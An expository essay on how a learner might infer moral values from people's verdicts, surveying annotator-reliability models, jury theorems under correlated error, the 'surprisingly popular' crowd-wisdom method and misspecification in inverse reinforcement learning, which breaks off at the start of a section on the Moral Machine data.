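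Almost everyone agrees that question order shouldn't affect a moral verdict, including people whose verdicts it affects. There is no such agreement that a reluctance to act is a bias. Baron and Goodwin study departures from utilitarian choice partly to explain why things turn out worse than they could, and utilitarians would gladly correct for this reluctance. Many other philosophers think doing harm really is worse than allowing it. A designer who removes the −1.85 from the woman's verdicts takes a side in that dispute on her behalf.

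Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg propose correcting moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and partiality. Researchers can test for each by giving the woman the accident statistics, checking that she has understood the scenario, and asking her to judge without knowing whether she would be in the car or on the road. If she then endorses swerving more often, the difference is a reasonable estimate of her bias, assuming that informed, clear and impartial judgments are better. Any remaining reluctance would count as part of her values under this proposal, though a committed utilitarian would still call it a mistake.

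She could also say whether she regards her own reluctance as a mistake. This seems the obvious test if the hidden fact is what she values, but it assumes that her opinion of her verdicts is more trustworthy than the verdicts themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have blind spots about their own biases and that trivial changes, such as question order, can alter how they assess their own values. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed a general principle about killing as a means and killing as a side effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% did after seeing them in the other. The 2015 study didn't find this effect, so general principles may be somewhat more stable than verdicts on cases.

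A designer might instead treat an influence as a bias if it grows when people think less. In two of the CNI studies, a distracting mental task increased the preference for inaction (from 0.47 to 0.52, and from 0.46 to 0.55) without detectably changing sensitivity to norms or consequences. This suggests that part of the reluctance to act is a mental shortcut. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and reflect, those participants judged pushing or dropping a man in front of a boxcar more harshly than the others did, and were less likely to rate it the same as flipping the switch (39% against 54%). More thought seems to have strengthened their objection to causing harm in this way. Both results can be true if people have a lazy habit of doing nothing as well as a considered objection to using someone as a means, but a single bias term would remove the objection along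 with the habit.

Gawronski and colleagues say that the parameter I could reflect either a general habit of not acting or an aversion to causing harm. To tell which, researchers could offer the woman choices where no one gets hurt, such as whether to move her savings to a better account. If she is just as reluctant to act there, even though she presumably wants the money, the habit becomes the more plausible explanation of her verdicts on swerving. This is the approach of learning the planner from cases where the values are known, and it works only if the same planner produces her choices in both kinds of case.

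If none of this settles which explanation is right, the learner can give each one a probability and choose the action with the higher expected value. Swerving is worth +1 if the reluctance is a bias and −0.85 if it is a duty, so the car should swerve if the probability of a bias is above 0.85/1.85, or about 46%. This calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing under both explanations. Her verdicts on swerving can't change that probability, so without a further assumption of the kind just described, the car's decision depends on the prior its designers chose.

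## How do annotator models tell carelessness from different values?

An annotator model estimates each person's reliability from everyone's verdicts together. This seems to remove the need to decide whether the woman's reluctance to swerve in the self-driving car case was a mistake, which someone had to do before correcting her verdicts. Most annotator models infer a single answer key and score each person against it. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, but it also lowers the scores of people who carefully apply different values.

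### An error table for each person

The standard model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records, where the true answers may be unknown. They give each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true answer. With two possible verdicts, the table reduces to two numbers: the share of wrong acts she calls "wrong" and the share of permissible acts she calls "permissible". A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore have different tables even if both are right 70% of the time.

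The learner needs the answers to calculate the tables, and the tables to calculate the answers. Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between the two. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the usual steps:

1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Calculate each person's error table as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer.
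4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, with the estimated share of wrong acts as the prior and the error tables as the likelihood model.

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that each person behaves the same way throughout and that her verdict depends on the act only through its true label, so all wrong acts are equally easy for her to recognise. It also assumes that people's errors are independent given the true label. People who share a moral view violate this last assumption because their verdicts differ from the true labels on the same acts.

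### Five annotators and two moral views

Suppose five people judge twelve acts. Four of the acts are plainly wrong, four are plainly harmless, and four are merciful lies like the doctor's. Ann and Bea think merciful lies are wrong, Dina and Emil think they are permissible, and Carl isn't paying much attention.

| | Four plainly wrong acts | Four harmless acts | Lies 1–3 | Lie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
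| Ann, Bea | all "wrong" | all "permissible" | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| Carl | three "wrong" | three "permissible" | "wrong" | "permissible" |
| Dina, Emil | all "wrong" | all "permissible" | "permissible" | "permissible" |

The majority condemns the first three lies and permits the fourth, each time by three to two. If these votes are correct, seven of the twelve acts are wrong. Dina and Emil each recognised only four of the seven, or 57%. Ann and Bea recognised all seven but also condemned the fourth lie, so each was right about four of the five permissible acts.

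The learner now re-estimates whether the fourth lie was wrong. If it was wrong, the probability of the five verdicts is 1 × 1 × 1/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.026. If it was permissible, the probability is 1/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 × 1 × 1, or 0.032. Multiplying these by the shares of wrong and permissible acts (7/12 and 5/12) and normalizing already gives a probability of 0.53 that the lie was wrong, even though the majority called it permissible.

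| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts recognised by Ann and Bea | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong acts recognised by Carl | 86% | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Wrong acts recognised by Dina and Emil | 57% | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Probability that lies 1–3 were wrong | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Probability that lie 4 was wrong | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Each round lowers Dina's and Emil's scores, so their verdicts on the lies count for less and their scores fall again. Carl matches the final key on nine of the twelve acts, while Dina and Emil each match it on only eight, so the careless annotator looks more reliable than the two careful ones. On the next act, a "permissible" from Carl will count as 3 to 1 evidence that the act is permissible, and one from Dina as only 2 to 1.

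The final probabilities are also far too extreme. Reversing the key for all four lies makes Ann and Bea the unreliable pair, but the best fit under that key makes the verdicts only about 2.8 times less probable. The whole difference comes from Carl, who happened to condemn three lies and permit one. The algorithm settled on the fit closest to its starting point, then calculated probabilities as if its error tables were exact. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the algorithm's solutions is hard to characterise in general.

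The verdicts contain a clue that Dina and Emil are not careless. Each "missed" four of the eight acts marked wrong in the final key, and they missed the same four. If their errors were independent, the two sets of four would match one time in 70.

### Spammers and hard questions

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models carelessness directly. It assumes that on each item an annotator either tries and gives the correct answer, or "spams" and answers from a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always clicking the first option. Her trustworthiness is the probability that she tries. Hovy and colleagues admit that people who try aren't always right, but the assumption keeps the model simple.

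MACE was tested on three language tasks with expert answers. On one, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its answers were 93% accurate, against 90% for majority vote. Across the three tasks, the best version's trustworthiness scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for how often each annotator agreed with the others. This is good evidence that MACE can identify careless annotators when a question has a known answer.

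In the five-annotator example, if we keep the final key and leave out the model's priors, the model fits Dina best as someone who tries on half of the acts and clicks "permissible" without reading on the other half. It fits Carl best as someone who also tries half the time and otherwise picks at random. Both therefore have a trustworthiness of 0.5. The model cannot represent someone who tried and disagreed.

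*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when researchers use such scores to remove people from surveys of opinion. Only two of the 22 datasets it considered had kept enough answers from known spammers. In one, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 items, and separate quality checks had identified 15% of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their work, and separate checks had identified 19% of the workers as spammers.

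Fleisig and colleagues scored people with MACE and two methods based on agreement, then removed the lowest scorers. On the crowd workers' survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmfulness ratings, MACE and one of the agreement methods did slightly better than keeping everyone, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people. As they removed more people, every method eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators.

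Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out mostly repeated one answer, so their responses were less random than those of genuine annotators. In a moral survey where most acts are permissible, someone who always clicks "permissible" would agree with the majority more often than a careful dissenter would.

Perhaps the dissenters only look unreliable because the lies are hard to judge. Item-response models, which come from the theory of exam design, allow for this by estimating how difficult each question is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, propose one called GLAD, in which

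P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × e)),

where a is the annotator's ability and e is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1.

Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers which of 160 photographs showed smiles of real enjoyment. GLAD's answers matched those of two trained experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. In a simulation where half of the items were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of answers wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4%, and majority vote 11.2%.

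GLAD could treat the lies as very hard instead of rating Dina and Emil as careless, but people who find a question very hard answer it more or less at random, and these answers are far from random. If all four people had tossed coins, the chance of Ann and Bea giving one answer and Dina and Emil giving the opposite answer on each of the four lies would be 1 in 4,096. Like Dawid and Skene's model, GLAD assumes that errors are independent, so it cannot represent two groups that each find the question easy but answer it differently.

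GLAD can also count a dissenter's votes in reverse, which is worse than discounting them. It does this when it estimates that an annotator has negative ability, meaning she is wrong more often than right. Whitehill and colleagues present this as protection against saboteurs and people who misunderstood the instructions. But if most of the twelve acts had been merciful lies, GLAD could have treated Dina's "permissible" as evidence that the lies were wrong.

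Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring care separately. The models in Whitehill et al. and Hovy et al. both allow for items whose answers are known in advance. If we score our five people on the eight plain acts alone, Carl gets six right and everyone else gets all eight. This separates him from the dissenters, provided that people pay as much attention to the lies as to the other acts. Repeating the questions later might also separate him, since he would probably change some of his answers. But anyone who sincerely defends one of the "plainly wrong" acts will fail the known-answer check and look careless.

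### Testing whether one answer key fits

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can indicate when a single answer key is the wrong model. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for interviews in which the researcher knows neither the right answers nor which respondents know them. "Right" means right by the culture's standards, so the method suits the interpretation of the hidden moral fact as a shared norm.

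The theory assumes that everyone shares one answer key, that people answer independently given the key, and that each person has the same competence on every question. Competence, D, is the probability of knowing the answer. People who don't know it guess among the L options, so a person's overall probability of being correct is D + (1 − D)/L. With five options, a person with competence 0.7 is right 76% of the time.

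Researchers can estimate competence without the answer key by measuring how often people's answers match. Two people match whenever both know the answer, and with probability 1/L otherwise. So with two options, the product of their competences should equal twice their share of matching answers, minus one. Dina and Emil match on all twelve acts, which gives a product of 1, so both must be fully competent. The same is true of Ann and Bea. But then Ann and Dina should also match every time, and they match on only eight acts, so no set of competences fits these figures.

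To check this for a whole group, researchers put everyone's corrected matches into a table and calculate its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table one underlying pattern accounts for, and the first is the largest. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) explains that researchers have judged whether there is a single culture by comparing the first eigenvalue with the second. A common rule of thumb is that the first should be at least three times the second. For our five annotators, counting each person as matching herself perfectly, the first two eigenvalues are about 2.9 and 1.5, a ratio of about two to one. The second pattern separates Dina and Emil from the other three.

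The test is much less sensitive to small minorities. If 80 careful people judged the twelve acts as Ann did and 20 judged them as Dina did, the ratio would be nearly five to one. The data would pass the test, and the 20 would look incompetent. Lacy and Snodgrass propose a different way to check whether the model fits.

Failing the test doesn't show that people have different values, either. Romney and colleagues say that the group may lack common knowledge of the subject, that the culture may not define the subject, or that something else may have gone wrong. Two people who misread the instructions in the same way would look like Dina and Emil. Romney and colleagues cite James Boster's study of how Aguaruna people name manioc plants, in which those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when asked again. But on moral questions, a committed dissenter could be perfectly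 consistent and still disagree with nearly everyone.

### An answer key for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each subpopulation its own correct answer to every item, instead of one answer shared by everyone. An annotator who tries gives her group's answer, and one who spams responds out of habit. The researcher must tell the model who belongs to which group. If Dina and Emil form one group and the other three form another, the model can give each group its own view of the lies, treat both dissenters as fully trustworthy, and still detect that Carl is spamming.

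Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the share of items on which the groups disagreed increased, MACE and four other single-answer methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG's trustworthiness scores correlated with the annotators' true scores at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes people do, so these figures measure how well it works when its assumptions hold.

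Estimating a small group's views takes a lot of data. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10%, even fifteen were not enough. When the groups almost never disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so a learner could mistake carelessness for a moral division.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by age, gender, race or education. They trained language models on the ratings NUTMEG had cleaned, then compared the models' predictions with the full spread of ratings in each group. These models predicted politeness better than models trained on majority votes or on every rating. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. They suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to those groups,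 such as how much they minded swearing in an otherwise kind remark.

The same could easily happen with moral verdicts. Suppose we group our annotators by age, and Ann and Dina are young while Bea, Carl and Emil are old. Under the model, Ann and Dina should then agree, and we can't use it to tell which of them is careless. Among the old, Carl agrees with Bea on three of the four lies, so Emil looks careless again. Researchers could instead group people by how they answer, which Ivey and colleagues mention but didn't test. That would put Dina and Emil together, but it would also give any two people who misread the question the same way their own key. Someone whose view no one shares would still look careless unless she had her own group.

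### A model of every annotator

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) learn how each annotator labels instead of modelling annotators in groups. They used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each foundation, an annotator marked whether the tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither. These labels describe what a tweet expresses, so they are not judgments of right and wrong.

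Ren and colleagues started with BERT, a language model that turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and added a layer that adjusts its prediction for each annotator. The simple version of the layer learns three numbers per person, one for their general leaning towards each label. The larger version learns a separate set of weights for each person, so two people can respond differently to the same features of a tweet. Ren and colleagues scored the predictions of individual labels by F1, which drops with both misses and false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions. Plain BERT scored 62.6, the simple layer 66.8 and the larger one 72.8. The gains were largest for authority and purity, where annotators agreed less than they did on care and fairness.

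The model does not separate values from carelessness. An annotator who clicked "neither" every time would be the easiest to predict. When Ren and colleagues replaced the simple layer's learned numbers with a count of how often each person used each label, the model performed about as well, so most of the layer's gain comes from overall labelling habits. People may use a label rarely because of their values, because they have a high threshold for using it, or because they are in a hurry.

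The larger layer's extra gain is more interesting because it depends on the content of the tweets. A general habit also can't explain why two annotators who saw similar tweets leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness. But many annotators never labelled the same tweets, so knowing who labelled a tweet may also help the model predict what the tweet is about. Ren and colleagues couldn't check what the layer had learned against the annotators' politics or moral views, because they had no information about either.

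Ren and colleagues also averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet. The larger layer did clearly worse than the simple one or plain BERT on this task. It had to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never labelled, which Ren and colleagues think added noise.

Jury learning, proposed by Mitchell Gordon and others in 2022, makes the choice of whose predictions to combine explicit. It trains on every pair of annotator and item, as Ren and colleagues do. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system fills the seats with modelled annotators and combines their predicted answers. This assumes that the model can predict what a person would say about an item she never saw. A jury of Ann, Bea and Dina would condemn the merciful lies, but replacing Bea with Emil would make the jury permit them. The method leaves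 the moral decision to whoever picks the jury. It also doesn't screen out careless jurors, because it can reproduce careless answers as readily as answers that reflect a juror's values.

### Can a language model outperform the people who define the truth?

*Beyond Human Judgment*, by Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska, compares language models with human annotators using a version of Dawid and Skene's model. Nearly 700 people marked which moral foundations appear in tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. Under the prior, annotators are right about 80% of the time when there are two options, although the data can override this. Skorski and Landowska added three language models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) to the annotators one at a time. They then ranked the people and models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of moral texts an annotator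 marks and the share of other texts left unmarked.

They report that the language models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators. In their figures, 38 of the 45 results (five foundations, three collections and three models) are at or above the 75th percentile. The models did worse at deciding whether a text had any moral content. They ranked near the middle on tweets, and two of the models apparently came last of seven on Reddit comments, which had only six human annotators. A fourth model, GPT-5 mini, was tested only on the news extracts, where it ranked below the median on three of the five foundations.

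But the answer key used to rank the models was based partly on their own judgments. Suppose a language model joins our five annotators and judges the eight plain acts as Ann and Dina do. If it condemns the merciful lies, the best-fitting key marks them as wrong, and is favored by about 730 to 1 over a key that marks them as permissible. If it permits them, the best-fitting key marks them as permissible, and is favored by about 90 to 1. The language model gets a perfect score in both cases.

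An added annotator has more influence when there are few others, and many of these texts had few human annotators. The news extracts had about 1.3 human annotations each, so a language model that labels every extract supplies roughly 43% of the labels. For the tweets and Reddit comments, its share is a little over 20%. On the news extracts, the three main models scored at or above the 75th percentile on every foundation. Their large share of the labels may have helped them, but the crowd workers who annotated the news may also have been less careful than the trained annotators who labeled the other texts.

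Skorski and Landowska also report that people missed 53% of the moral content on average, while the language models missed 19% but raised more false alarms (16% against 10%). Because people rarely mark a foundation that isn't there, the key can include content that most of them missed. For care in the Reddit comments, the average annotator marked 58% of the texts that expressed it and 5% of those that didn't. A "yes" from such a person favors the presence of care by about 11 to 1, while a "no" favors its absence by only about 2 to 1. Before allowing for how common such texts are, one "yes" therefore outweighs two "no"s. This is reasonable if the people who said "no" overlooked something. If they had a narrower idea of what counts as care, the annotator model has treated a difference of interpretation as an oversight.

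An independent expert reviewed some of the posts where the language models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models in most cases. This review didn't rely on the answer key, but it came from one person and covered only posts where the models had marked more. In an earlier study, Skorski and Landowska counted a text as moral if at least one person had marked it, and by that standard the language models missed more than expected. Whether the models look more sensitive than people therefore depends on how researchers decide which texts count as moral.

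"Better than three quarters of annotators" therefore means that a language model's labels were closer than most people's to a weighted consensus that included its own labels. The model may still be useful, since a consensus of many people is often more accurate than most of its members, and a model trained on many people's writing might come close to one. For tweets, researchers could also check the consensus by asking the people who wrote them what they meant. For the doctor's lie, they have no such person to ask, so a low score for Dina would show only that she disagreed with the consensus.

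## Why can a large majority still mislead the learner?

A consensus of many people can be wrong if whatever misled one of them also misled the rest. The usual argument for trusting large majorities is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, which rules this out by assuming that people's errors are independent. It also assumes that everyone has the same reliability, above 0.5. Under these assumptions, adding people makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows.

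If each judge has a reliability of 0.55, the majority of 101 judges is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. If the reliability is 0.45, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. Each verdict is like a toss of the same slightly loaded coin, so as the number of judges grows, the share of correct verdicts settles near the reliability, which is above one half in the first case and below it in the second.

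### Errors with a common cause

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several common causes that can cause people to err together, including shared evidence, shared concepts, and distractions such as noise or heat. For example, two strangers who learned the same catechism as children may condemn the doctor's lie for the same bad reason.

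The correlation ρ measures how much people tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if whether one person is right is unrelated to whether another is, and 1 if everyone is always right or wrong together. Suppose reliability is 0.6 and ρ is 0.1. A person is then right 64% of the time when another person is right, and 54% of the time when the other is wrong. This link is weak enough to go unnoticed. It would arise, for example, if each person had a 32% chance of adopting the same preacher's verdict and otherwise judged independently.

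Even this weak link destroys most of the value of a large crowd. Correlation multiplies the variance of the share of correct verdicts by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so n judges carry roughly the information of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand judges count as about ten. A million also count as about ten, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 people call an act wrong and 400 call it permissible. The learner starts with even odds and assumes a reliability of 0.6. If she treats the verdicts as independent, the margin of 200 gives an evidence ratio of 1.5²⁰⁰, a number with 36 digits. If she scales the crowd down to ten judges with the same split, the margin is about two and the ratio is 2.2 to 1.

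| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent judges | Posterior that the act was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.57 |

These posteriors are rough because ρ measures correlation only between pairs of people, and many patterns of shared error have the same ρ. If people's reliability varies smoothly from question to question (following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), the posterior at ρ = 0.1 is 0.67, close to the table's value. But when a thousand people all agree, the scaled-down crowd gives 0.98 and the beta model gives more than 0.9999.

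### Questions that mislead most people

One way to rescue Condorcet's theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. Among people who all heard the same misleading witness, the remaining errors may be independent. However, these people are probably wrong more often than right, which violates the theorem's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people are always more likely to be right than wrong.

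Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a theorem that avoids the problem by letting reliability vary with the circumstances. Reliability can fall below 0.5, as long as it exceeds 0.5 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups still do better, but the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither side), rather than 1.

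Suppose people have a reliability of 0.6 on four moral questions out of five and 0.4 on the fifth, and nobody can tell which kind of question they are facing. When 600 of 1,000 people say "wrong", the evidence ratio is 4 to 1 and the posterior is 0.8. The posterior is still 0.8 if 600,000 of a million say it. The correlation between two people's errors is only about 0.026, so a learner who looked at pairs of people would see little sign of a problem.

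The learner also can't estimate the correlation between people's errors from their agreement alone. People may agree because they share a bias or because they recognise the same truth, and the learner needs some questions with known answers to distinguish these cases.

### What past majorities show

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably guilty of some serious, large-scale wrong that it hasn't recognised. He offers two arguments, both addressed to moral realists.

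Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did something we now find appalling, such as enslaving people or torturing prisoners, and Williams suspects that many of those involved sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while keeping slaves and crucifying people. Hundreds of generations have believed they had the right values, and Williams thinks it naïve to assume that ours is the first to be correct. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

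His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It could be mistaken, for example, about the moral standing of animals or fetuses, how harshly to punish, or what it owes the distant poor. If we are 95% confident that we are not catastrophically wrong on each of 15 independent issues, the probability that we have avoided catastrophic error on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

Williams thinks this figure is generous, partly because many of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. When mistakes exclude each other, we are more likely to be making at least one of them. If all 15 did, the probability of being right on everything would fall to 25%. But if the 15 beliefs all depend on whether our general moral outlook is sound, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the probability could be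 as high as 95%. Williams's inductive argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on how the possible errors are related.

If most Romans thought slavery permissible and most people today think it wrong, at least one large majority is mistaken, provided both were judging the same moral fact. Such a reversal would be almost impossible under Condorcet's conditions, so those conditions almost certainly failed for the Romans, for us, or for both. On the shared-norm reading, however, neither majority need be mistaken, because each could be correctly describing its own society's norms.

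It is harder to say how often majorities go wrong. We remember slavery because opinion about it reversed, and rarely count the questions on which the Romans would have agreed with us, such as whether it is wrong to murder one's neighbours. A survey of free citizens would also have left out the enslaved, so some of the failure may come from who was asked rather than from human moral judgment in general. Nor can we measure how much more reliable people are today, since we would be using our own judgments to judge both periods. The history is good evidence that a majority can be badly wrong on a particular question, but not that majorities are wrong more often than right. Williams's own arithmetic assumes that we are right 95% of the time on each issue.

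### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

A learner that treats correlated verdicts as independent has a misspecified model, meaning one that doesn't match the process that produced the verdicts. Pukdee and colleagues cite several proofs that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true values when the data follow that model. No model of human judgment is exactly right, so it also matters whether a small mismatch leads to a small error.

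*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner infers what people value from what they do. It first shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a vehicle, then for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the learner's assumptions only at the exact actions the learner happened to observe, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

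Hong and colleagues' second result shows that the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. The bound requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some value makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. They show that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition, and warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

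Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played. This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number, and the researchers could check its estimate against the right answer, which nobody can do for the doctor's lie.

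Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates with unlimited data. A learner who uses it will identify the best course of action as long as people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if their errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. When there are two options, this means the majority must be right about every case. To rank all courses of action correctly, the learner needs people to follow the Boltzmann formula, though she may have the wrong β. She also needs to know how much people discount the future and what their actions are likely to lead to. Skalse and Abate point out that these results require an exact match, and that being slightly wrong about discounting would presumably do only slight damage.

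Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of numbers, which can be tiny even when the two sets rank everything in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's own measure depends on the ranking of possible courses of action and ignores overall scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that none of the three standard models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in what people do.

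The choice of measure matters most for close votes. If 50.1% of people favour the truth, an influence that changes one verdict in 500 reverses the result. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this error is negligible because the inferred values barely move, but by Skalse and Abate's it is the largest possible. A reversal does little harm if the options are almost equally good, but a close vote doesn't prove that they are.

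*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, however small, makes the number of comparisons needed to rank n options jump from order n log n to order n². Some increase makes sense, because a learner who can't summarise each option by one score may have to examine every pair. But the claim needs checking, because the paper's formula requires more data as the departure gets smaller, and the paper also says that the jump happens only when the departure exceeds a certain size. Whether or not the claim holds, extra comparisons from people who share a bias would only measure the biased verdicts more precisely.

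### Allowing for shared error

The simplest remedy is to cap the effective number of judges, as in the table. This prevents absurd certainty, but the learner has to estimate or assume the correlation, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the posterior from 0.999 to 0.69. Like lowering β, a cap can weaken the majority's influence but not reverse it.

A learner can also put a prior on the bias itself. Suppose a society profits from some practice. If the practice is permissible, the learner expects the majority to say so with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, she expects self-interest to lead the majority to call it permissible anyway with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds, a majority for "permissible" raises the probability that it is permissible only to 0.66, while a majority for "wrong" raises the probability that it is wrong to 0.91. People who condemn a practice they profit from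 therefore provide stronger evidence than people who defend it. The 0.5 is hard to choose because it depends on how often the learner thinks self-interest has corrupted moral judgment before, which in turn depends on moral views she already holds.

Researchers can also look for judges whose errors have different sources. If the errors of a thousand people from one society have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, those people count as about ten independent judges. If 200 people come from each of five societies, with the same correlation within each society and none between them, they count as about 48. But the errors of different societies are often related. On Williams's account, nearly all societies have oppressed people on irrelevant grounds and exploited foreigners. Asking people in five slaveholding societies about slavery would have added little to asking people in one. Discussion exposes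 each person to more evidence and more points of view, but it makes everyone's evidence more alike.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that can overrule the majority. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then pick whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, many of whom presumably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the method gave the correct answer.

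In theory, the method works because people's predictions of the vote fall between two possible results. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People who know these figures but aren't sure which applies will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, so the method picks no, which is correct. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only people's votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, because two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have different answers.

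Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, their method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and modest for general knowledge, at 14%. The method can also correct a bias that nearly everyone shares. Because people know that expensive paintings are rare, they are reluctant to call one expensive. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

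None of these were moral questions. Suppose that in a slaveholding society 80% call slavery permissible and expect 95% to agree, while the 20% who call it wrong expect 85% to disagree with them. The average prediction for "permissible" is then 93%, higher than the actual 80%, so the method picks "wrong". But it would also pick the view of a 20% minority that secretly approved of cruelty, if the other 80% underestimated their number. The method's guarantee rests on the assumption that each answer is more common when it is true than when it is false. For moral verdicts, this amounts to assuming that people respond to the moral facts, which the evolutionary debunking argument calls into question. Prelec and colleagues also say that the method can only find the answer best supported by the evidence people have, which may be misleading. In a society where nobody doubts slavery and everyone knows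 that nobody does, the method would return the majority's view.

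## What have models fitted to the Moral Machine data assumed and found?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. It has collected roughly forty million verdicts, and researchers have fitted three main likelihood models to parts of the data. The models make broadly similar assumptions about how one person weighs one dilemma, but they handle disagreement between people differently.

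### A car with no brakes

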